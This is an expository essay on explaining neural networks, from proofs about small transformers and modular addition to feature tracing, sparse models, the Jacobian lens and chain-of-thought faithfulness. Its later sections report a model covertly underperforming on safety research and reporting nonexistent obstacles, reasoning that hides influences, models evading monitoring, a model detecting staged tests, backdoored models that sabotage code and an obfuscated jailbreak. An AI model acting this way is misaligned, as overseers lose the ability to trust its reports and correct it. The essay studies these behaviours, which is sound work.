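The attention scores come from a table that the network computes by multiplying four matrices. The pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in this table. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from the table in the network they studied most closely. Before the network divides the scores by a constant, the remainder changes the difference between any two scores by less than 1.85. Raising a number by 1 adds about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder is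 harmless.

This is hard to prove without multiplying out the matrices, the computationally intensive step that the shortest proofs avoid. One standard rule is that a product of matrices can't stretch anything by more than the product of their maximum stretches. For the four remainders, these maximums are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which allows an error of 43, enough to confuse numbers that are six apart. A rule that takes less computation uses only the overall size of each matrix and allows an error of 2,732, about six times the difference in score between 0 and 63.

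Both rules allow for the case where each matrix outputs exactly what the next one stretches most. The real remainders look like noise and don't line up this way. The best rule that Gross and colleagues found allows an error of up to 5.7, but a version quick enough to compute for the shortest proofs allows up to 97.

They call this problem "compounding structureless errors" and suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the noise fails to build up. If so, the problem would get worse with depth. The bound of 43 is about 23 times the true error. If each layer of a ten-layer network multiplied the overestimate by that much, the final bound would be too large by a factor of about 40 trillion. The overestimate may grow more slowly in real networks, but a method that proves 70% for one layer could easily prove nothing for ten.

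### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 if there are twelve hours. It has become a standard test case for explaining the algorithms that networks learn, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still uses it. The networks usually work with a larger clock, but even one with 59 hours has only 3,481 pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can check every one.

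In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a one-layer transformer solves the task by adding angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 stands at 240° and 6 at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, where 2 stands. To add a and b, the network gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(k(a + b − c)),

where k is the angle between neighbouring numbers. This is highest for the correct answer. The network uses several circles with different values of k, so that a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another.

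Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks tend to use a different algorithm. They named Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 8 and 6 the midpoint lies at 210°, and doubling this angle again gives 420°. The scores are now proportional to

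|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where the first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The numbers 8 and 2 stand opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself and this circle provides no information about their sum. Zhong and colleagues also found that networks switch abruptly between the two algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention change, and that many run several imperfect Pizzas side by side.

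Even the Pizza account turned out to be incomplete. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) compared both formulas with the scores of a supposed Pizza network. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variation and the Pizza formula 86%. The Pizza formula does worse because many neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)). This term helps the correct answer most when the two numbers are opposite each other, which is where the Pizza formula fails.

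Yip and colleagues also explained how the network doubles the angle. Earlier researchers had only confirmed that it does so by running every input. If s is half the sum of the two angles, the neurons together approximate the integral

∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle of values of φ. Each neuron supplies the area of one rectangle under the curve, as in a school exercise on integration. The true error of this approximation is 3% to 5%. The error that they could rule out without running every input is much larger, at 48% to 70%. Here too the account is much more accurate than anyone can cheaply prove.

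McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For instance, 10 is the only number in that range with remainders of 3 and 10. Similarly, each circle in the network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that all the circles favour. They show that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock if each neuron follows a simple wave, an assumption their experiments support.

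This account covers more networks than the earlier ones but gives less detail about each. It doesn't determine whether the scores depend on the distance between a and b, which is where the Clock and Pizza formulas differ. Even if it is correct, we still need the more detailed work to explain why a particular network gave 2 a particular score.

### Using proofs to compare accounts

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about how networks solve a related task. The network receives two reorderings of five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 reorderings, so 14,400 inputs are possible. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that networks represent the reorderings as matrices and multiply them. A year later, Stander and colleagues concluded that the neurons instead sort reorderings into families, such as all those that move the third object to first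 place.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions of the neurons are correct but incomplete. They proposed an account that combines the two and describes how the neurons work together. To test it on a network, they built an idealised version that follows the account exactly. The idealised network is so symmetrical that a single run shows how far the correct answer's score leads on every input. They also calculated a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must also give the correct answer.

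Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Using their account of how the networks work, they proved that 45 of them were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. For roughly half the networks, they proved nothing. Many of these differed from the account in ways they could identify, such as lacking some of the neurons it requires, so the failed proofs reflected real gaps in the account.

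The account based on families proved nothing for any network. Stander and colleagues had supported it by altering parts of the network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which the account can't be right, and the results also seemed to support it. In this case, the proofs distinguished between the accounts better than the usual tests did.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare several mechanistic interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity. They consider compact proofs promising because that method takes many of these standards into account. Jaburi also worked on the study of reorderings, so their assessment isn't independent.

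### Estimates instead of proofs

Worst-case proof may be too strict a standard, since the account based on families scores 0% even though it contains true observations about the neurons. Wu and colleagues accept this objection and treat a high score as strong evidence for an account, but a low score as only weak evidence against it.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, proposes replacing proofs with heuristic estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) sets out the approach, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection between them. A heuristic estimator takes the arguments found so far and returns a best guess, which it may revise when it receives another argument.

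For the noise in the attention scores, this approach gives a much closer estimate than the worst-case rule. The noise's overall size, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about 12. The worst-case rule multiplies the sizes of the four matrices and gives an upper limit of 1,932. If we presume instead that the matrices are unrelated, each of the three multiplications reduces the expected size by a factor of √32, because the matrices being multiplied share a dimension of length 32. The estimate is then 1,932 ÷ 181, or about 10.7, and is just as easy to calculate.

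However, the estimate is slightly below the true value, so it is not an upper limit. We know it is close only because someone multiplied out the matrices. If training had aligned two of them, the same calculation could have been badly wrong, and nothing in it would have revealed the error.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that short heuristic arguments may exist for large networks even when there are no short proofs, or no compact explanation that a person could understand. It suggests using these arguments to detect inputs on which a network reaches its output in an unusual way. This could be valuable for safety, but an argument that nobody can understand does not explain the output.

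It is also unclear what makes a heuristic argument good. A proof checker should accept all valid proofs and no invalid ones. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) looks for similar requirements for estimates and describes an algorithm that meets two of them. The estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and estimates should be consistent with anything that has been proved. Even with these requirements, someone can cherry-pick by presenting only the connections that push an estimate in one direction. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* gives examples in which cherry-picking keeps estimates from settling on reasonable values.

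### What would show that exact accounts scale

Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether their method can work for larger networks. They think the answer depends largely on whether researchers can understand such networks accurately.

The most convincing evidence would be a series of trained networks with, say, one, two, four and eight layers, in which the proven accuracy stays within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. The proofs would have to take far less computation than running every input, and that computation should grow roughly in line with the number of weights. The networks should include ordinary layers of neurons as well as attention, and should learn a task that nobody has a formula for in advance. In modular addition and reordering, researchers knew the relevant mathematics before they looked inside the network.

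If the proven accuracy fell to 0% at two or four layers while the measured errors stayed small, that would support the suspicion that noise has no short explanation. It wouldn't confirm it, because someone might still find a better proof, as happened when the proven accuracy for the largest-of-four networks rose from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Heuristic estimates can be tested against random sampling that uses the same amount of compute. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that they do better on plain layered networks that are wide and have random weights. It leaves open whether they can do so on very deep or narrow networks, and describes trained networks as a key challenge. Trained weights contain structure that random weights lack, and finding it may require a record of how training produced them. Until heuristic estimates work on trained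 networks, they can't replace proofs for the networks whose outputs people want to explain.

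## How much of a large language model's computation has been explained

Researchers could check their accounts of modular addition by running the networks on every input. Nobody can do this with a commercial language model, whose neurons are also harder to interpret. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept across many neurons. Researchers call this superposition. To explain a large model, they usually first translate its activations into other units, then trace how those units affect each other and the output.

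### Translating activations into features

The best-known tool for the translation is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the list of numbers a layer produces for one token as

activation = strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + … + error.

Researchers call each direction a feature, which here means a pattern inside the model that may correspond to a concept such as Texas, rather than an input such as income. An autoencoder has many more features than the layer has neurons, but nearly all the strengths are 0 on any one token. Training minimises the squared error plus λ times a penalty for active features, which is much the same trade-off between error and size that Søgaard sees in every explanation.

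A transcoder is similar, but it predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so it imitates the layer's computation instead of describing its result. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later layers. They trained one with 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, where they work.

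The small model's transcoder left a normalised error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active on an average token. For Haiku the error was 21.7%, with 235 active. Such errors are partly systematic. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error that autoencoders leave, and that larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same text as smaller ones.

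Errors also build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the small model's neurons with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for only 50% of prompts. They used prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This leaves out both the easiest tokens and those the model got wrong, so the figure for ordinary text could be higher or lower.

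### Tracing one output

To explain a single output, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at each layer and token, and add these errors to the replacement model as fixed numbers. They also freeze the attention weights at their values for that prompt, as Golden did. The replacement then gives exactly the original's output, but only because they built it to match.

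The loan network shows that such a match can mean little. Suppose the replacement is the earlier formula that leaves out savings, 8·max(0, x1 + x3 − 1) − 2. Its score for (1,1,0) is 4 points too low. An error term of 4 corrects the score, but the approval then comes entirely from that term and remains unexplained. For (1,1,1) the formula needs no error term, so we can't tell from this case that it ignores savings.

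Once attention is frozen, we can divide up what reaches each feature exactly. The contribution of one feature to another is

strength of the first feature × weight from the first to the second,

and these contributions, with those from the prompt's tokens and the error terms, add up to the second feature's input. An attribution graph draws all of this as a network of arrows that ends at one output token.

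Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, discuss the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

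### What the graph leaves out

We can measure how much of an output comes from error terms. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every arrow and scale the arrows into each point so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the values along each path and add up the paths, so a path through arrows of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and 39% from error terms. With ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer, 37% came from the prompt.

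These shares vary widely between prompts. One prompt hid a request for malicious software in oddly spelled words with scattered capitals. The model refused, but almost everything in the graph for those words was an error term, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

Freezing attention causes a different kind of loss, because the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier in the text, but not that the model copied it because it followed "Aunt" last time. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B, but not the step that picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are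 essentially useless. The error terms don't include this loss, because the graph is built with the original attention weights.

The graphs also show only active features. Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features switch off when the question is about someone well known. To explain why the model answered, we would have to mention inactive features, and there are tens of millions of those.

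Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so researchers have to prune it. By default, Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of points to about a tenth, which lowers the behaviour explained by about 20%. They measure the behaviour explained with a completeness score, the share of the inputs to important points that doesn't come from errors or deleted points. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph of 236 points scored 0.87, one of 55 scored 0.70 and one of 27 scored 0.58.

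Finally, a person has to say what each feature means, usually by looking at texts that activate it. Arithmetic offers a rare chance to check these labels, because researchers can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plot when a feature is active. One feature labelled "the sum ends in 5" turned out to mean "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". The researchers made many such mistakes, and say that labels for vaguer subjects, such as different kinds of refusal, are probably worse. A single feature can also be narrower than the concept researchers are looking for. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. They work around this by grouping features by hand, which loses more detail.

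### Testing the graph on the original model

Because a graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku completed the Dallas prompt with "Sacramento". This is good evidence that a representation of the state affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the rest of the graph is correct.

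Addition gave a more mixed result. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, which fits the graph, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of the first feature's influence on the second had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew with every further layer. Some of the agreement is automatic because the usual test holds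 part of the model fixed after the change, which forces the effects in that part to match the graph. The test also keeps attention frozen, so it misses effects that work through changes in attention. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the final output.

They estimate that their graphs gave insight they judged satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. We can't combine this quarter with the 50% of matching tokens or the 61% of influence into one figure for how much of the model they explained, because each is a share of something different.

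### Models trained to be easier to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) share Rudin's preference for building a readable model over explaining an unreadable one. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to 0 after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

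The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still reach a loss of 0.15 when they fixed everything else at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in normal models with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that task.

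One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and the account of how it works includes no error term. One neuron is positive for both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

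Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It computes the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake even with the rest of it intact, and so did normal models of similar ability. Because the mistake was not known beforehand, predicting it was a harder test of the explanation than fitting cases people had already seen.

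These explanations cover easy cases. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day studying each by hand. The components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them, so the same components may do other things on other text. In the bracket circuit, six channels alone have 283 connections.

The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as normal models of similar ability. At a fixed size, a sparser model is easier to read but less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is both easier to read and more capable, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They doubt that this kind of model will ever match the leading ones.

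To explain a normal model, researchers tried training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the quotation signal in the sparse model and translated the change across, the normal model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. This is promising, but the sparse model is now a surrogate for the normal one and can be wrong about it in the same ways a transcoder can.

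*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models one at a time, far more than in a normal model. It also concludes that people can explain a large fraction of all the weights, but this result is less informative because it counts the zeros, which need no explanation.

### Reading words from the middle of a model

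A newer method gives up most of the computation and looks for a small part that matters. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied recent Claude models with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a slight change in the activations would change the final layer at that token and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives one table of coefficients, J, per layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then computes

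word scores = U × J × activation,

where U is the model's own table for turning its final activations into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

The lens is approximate by design because it replaces all the remaining layers with an average slope. In the loan network, the average slope for income is 4, but the actual slope is 8 at (1, 1, 1) and 0 at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2).

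Even so, the words often match steps that don't appear in the text. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through the layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers to four questions, about the capital, language, continent and currency, to the correct ones for China.

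Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activations that a few of these word patterns can reproduce. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport, for example, and then name it. They tried to change the answer by swapping patterns, and with the lens's patterns the new answer reached the model's top five in 88% of trials. They then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Swapping the inside part, which held only 6–7% of the representation's variation, succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping the outside part succeeded in 5%.

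Percentages of variation can therefore be a poor guide to how much of an output we have explained. When the researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. Whether the J-space can explain an output depends on the task. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish when asked, so an explanation of that continuation based on the lens would have been wrong.

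The basic version of the lens finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

### A model's written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models now write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer. This is the only explanation of an output that anyone can read without special tools. But the model produces it the same way as any other text, so it may be plausible without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

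When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph shows only the parallel paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum, not this procedure. Haiku wrote the description after the answer, so the description can't have helped to produce it, though reasoning written before an answer might.

To test whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer, researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. If the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they concluded that the model had used it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned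 the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The written reasoning therefore often omits something that affected the answer, although the reasons it does give may also have affected it.

OpenAI ran a test with a similar design in 2026, after its researchers noticed that their model GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. They gave it matching programming tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were presented as safety research and 16% when they were presented as capability work. In most of the sessions that had first raised suspicion, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse,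 though it sometimes expressed a brief ethical doubt. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggests that the model treats such tasks as dubious without openly refusing them. Whatever the reason, the framing affected the result, and someone reading the reasoning would usually not have found out.

Companies often ask only for monitorability, a weaker requirement than faithful explanation, which means that someone reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour. A text can meet this requirement while leaving out most of what led to the answer. A July 2025 position paper by researchers from several leading companies argued that developers should try to preserve monitorability. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) quotes the paper's main uncertainty, which is how far models write out their reasoning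 because they need to rather than because they tend to. The text has to carry part of the computation when a task is too hard to do without writing, but it may be optional when the task is easy.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its documentation reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as The Stack noted. The evidence that Astra could evade monitoring came largely from tests that told it to. OpenAI had seen no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent text, and it thought the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as we would expect if hard tasks force the model to write out its reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. But Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found the later GPT-6.2 Astra better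 than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests.

Changes in model design could let more of a model's computation happen without any text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which does this by passing activations through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety researchers told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until models' reasoning steps were completely opaque.

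### Whether full reverse engineering is worth attempting

Gao and colleagues say their ultimate goal is to understand a model's computations fully, but they don't expect to do this directly for the largest models. They would like to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and hope the same circuits recur in normal models and at larger sizes. They would probably need programs to read the circuits. They concede that capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

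Neel Nanda's work on modular addition was an early success of full reverse engineering, but his aims have since become more modest. In 2025, his team at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler classifiers at detecting harmful requests. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and his colleagues explained that the team now starts from a practical safety problem, tries the simplest method first and measures progress on a concrete task. On this view, a partial account is good if it helps someone do something they couldn't do otherwise.

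The Jacobian lens has had some success by that standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario designed to get it to blackmail an executive, but the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the scenario. When Anthropic's researchers switched off the internal patterns corresponding to these words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This finding matters to anyone who relies on such tests, but it explains only a small part of how the model produced its responses.

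In *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt the whole project of mechanistic interpretability. They compare large models to complex systems such as the weather, which scientists do not explain molecule by molecule. They think it may be impossible to compress a terabyte-sized model into an account a person can grasp, and they recommend working from the top down by studying patterns spread across many neurons. Rao's complexity gap partly supports their view, though it doesn't show how often a shorter account would be wrong.

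Gao's side and Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree partly about how long an explanation has to be to reach a given accuracy as models grow. Researchers could measure this by drawing prompts at random from ordinary text and changing words or internal features. People or programs that have only the explanation, and not the model, would then predict the effect on the output. Researchers could repeat the test on models from a few million weights up to the size of GPT-3. If the explanation needed for, say, 90% accuracy grew much more slowly than the model, full reverse engineering would look feasible. If it grew as fast as the model, Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right about explanations for people, even if a program could still use them.

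Gao and colleagues have plotted circuit size against accuracy, but only for 20 tasks with two possible answers each. Testing on randomly chosen prompts is essential because researchers have so far mostly reported the cases that worked.

The pragmatic position needs a different comparison. Researchers already train models with hidden faults, such as one that sabotages the code it writes. The lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of that model's replies to ordinary requests. Researchers could give auditors many such models, mixed with normal ones, and count how many more of the faulty ones they catch with the lens than by reading outputs and written reasoning alone. A large gain would justify using partial accounts, even if no one completes a full one.

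## What can be exact when the output is drawn by chance

Tracing a language model's computation can explain why one word scored higher than another. But a program usually picks the next word at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to be picked, so even an exact explanation of the scores doesn't fully explain the text a user sees.

### Probabilities, draws and rounding

When people call a language model "probabilistic", they may mean only that it computes probabilities. A formula called softmax turns the model's scores into probabilities. Chance plays no part in this step, because the input and the weights fix every probability. The loan network gives the applicant (1,1,0) a score of 2 and an approval probability of 0.88 every time we run it.

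Chance affects the output only when someone uses the probability to make a random draw. So far the bank has approved every applicant whose score is above 0. Suppose it now draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and approves the loan if the number is below the network's probability. It then refuses 12% of applicants at (1,1,0). A bank is unlikely to do this deliberately, but programs usually choose a language model's words in a similar way. They give each word a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, draw a number, and choose the word whose stretch contains it.

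Users can adjust how much the draw matters with a setting called temperature, T, which divides every score before the softmax:

probability of word i = e^(score of i / T) ÷ the sum of e^(score of j / T) over all words j.

If we treat approval and refusal as two words with scores of 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives approval the same probability as before, 0.88. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 0.73, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.98. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the word with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

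Most programs make these draws with a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that produces random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From a seed of 7 it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11. Dividing these by 16 gives draws of 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875, and anyone who starts from 7 gets the same draws.

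Rounding is a separate source of variation. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the same model may give slightly different scores to the same text, which can change the output even at temperature 0.

### What explains one refusal

Suppose the bank logs a draw of 0.93 for an applicant at (1,1,0) and refuses the application. Applying the network's equations to the application gives a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. The rule is to approve only if the draw is below 0.88, so the bank refuses. This is the kind of deduction that Hempel's deductive-nomological model requires, and it is as exact as any explanation of the network's score.

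Without the log, we can deduce only that the probability of refusal was 12%. That figure is also exact, but we can't deduce the refusal itself from it.

The explanation that mentions the draw is useful to the applicant, even though they can't change a random number, because it shows that the bank could have approved the same form. If another applicant at (1,1,0) had a draw of 0.40 and got the loan, the draw is the only difference between them. An explanation that mentioned only the missing guarantor would hide this.

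The guarantor matters for a different comparison. At (1,1,1) the probability of approval is 0.998, so a draw of 0.93 would have led to approval. As with other why-questions, the answer depends on the comparison, and we can answer both versions exactly because the draw was recorded.

### Whether unlikely outcomes can be explained

Philosophers of science faced such cases long before language models existed, because many scientific laws give only probabilities. Hempel's inductive-statistical model, from the 1960s, explains an event with premises that include a statistical law and make the event probable instead of certain. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a patient with breast cancer. The law is that a mutation in the BRCA1 gene makes the disease more likely, and the particular fact is that this patient has the mutation.

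*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes two conditions that Hempel attached to this model, one of which is that the probability should be as close as possible to 1. On his view, an explanation should give us grounds to expect what happened. The approval of one applicant at (1,1,0) might meet this condition, since its probability is 0.88, but the refusal of another would not. This is odd because both decisions came from the same network, form and rule.

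Hempel's other condition, maximal specificity, requires the explanation to use all the relevant knowledge available. Someone who knows from the log that the draw was 0.93 can no longer use the figure of 0.88, because given that draw the probability of approval is 0. A statistical explanation of a sampled word therefore holds only for people who don't know the draw.

Erasmus and colleagues want to allow statistical explanations of improbable events. They argue that further information may lower an event's probability, and so make its explanation worse, without making the event less explainable. This fits their general thesis that complexity never removes an explanation. But it contradicts their own account of Hempel's model, in which the mutation could not explain a patient's cancer if cancer were improbable given the mutation.

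Peter Railton proposed a way round the problem in 1978, in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*. His example was the decay of a radioactive nucleus, which physics treats as pure chance. From the theory and the state of the nucleus, we deduce the exact probability that it decays in a given period. We then add separately that it did decay. Only the probability is deduced, so it doesn't matter whether that number is high or low. Applied to the refusal, this gives "the probability of refusal was 0.12, for these reasons, and the bank refused". Every statement in it is true, and none implies that the refusal was to be expected.

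Richard Jeffrey argued in 1969 that a statistical explanation need not be an argument for expecting the event. If a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, we need to understand the process of tossing coins, and we understand it just as well when it produces a rare result as when it produces a common one. Wesley Salmon reached a similar conclusion with his statistical-relevance model, published two years later. In this model, we explain an event by sorting cases into classes according to every factor that changes the probability, then saying which class the event belongs to. The loan network's eight corners fall into three such classes. The probability of approval is 0.998 for (1,1,1), 0.88 for applicants with income and just one of the other two inputs, and 0.12 for everyone else. Our applicant belongs to the middle class whether the bank approved the loan or refused it.

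Jeffrey and Salmon seem right that the two outcomes deserve the same treatment. In demanding high probability, Hempel confuses how confident we could have been beforehand with how well we can account for the result afterwards. But Salmon's and Railton's models are harder to apply to a computer. Salmon requires a class that no further relevant factor could divide, and the draw does divide it, since every draw below 0.88 leads to approval and every draw above it to refusal. Railton intended his model for processes that are truly a matter of chance, and a pseudo-random generator isn't one, because the seed and the number of earlier draws determine the next draw. By their standards, the 0.88 reflects our ignorance of the seed, and the full explanation of the refusal is the deduction from the draw. If the program instead takes its random numbers from physical noise in a circuit, their models may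 apply directly.

When a model writes a surprising word, most users would ask why it wrote that word instead of a more likely one. David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that we can explain why a chance event happened by describing what led up to it, but never why it happened instead of the alternative, because everything that led up to it was equally present in the cases that turned out the other way. His argument is convincing for radioactive nuclei. For a language model, it holds only if nobody recorded the random draw that selected the word, because that draw is what differed between the cases.

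### Explaining accuracy instead

Erasmus and colleagues use Hempel's statistical model to explain a network's accuracy. They treat details of the training procedure as the statistical laws and the nature of the training data as the particular facts. If these make it probable that the network's outputs are accurate, they explain its accuracy. This would explain why the mammogram network so often agrees with radiologists.

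Páez objects that this changes what is being explained. Hempel wanted to explain individual events, and knowing that a network is reliable doesn't tell us how it reached any particular output. Saying that a reliable cat detector will very probably recognise a cat only repeats that it is reliable. Páez also can't see how details of a training procedure could become statistical laws, and Erasmus and colleagues don't explain how.

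Páez is right on both points, though there is nothing wrong with wanting to explain a network's accuracy. The mammogram network agreed with radiologists more often in the clinic than on test images. Its training was the same in both cases, so facts about training alone can't account for both figures, and the premises of an explanation would also have to describe the conditions of use.

A statistical law fits most naturally when the output is drawn by chance, a case neither side considers. A trained network doesn't behave randomly, as Páez points out, but a language model's text depends on both the network and a random draw. "Any applicant with a score of 2 has an 88% chance of approval" is a general statistical statement about the two together, and it applies to individual decisions, as Hempel intended.

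### Different answers at temperature zero

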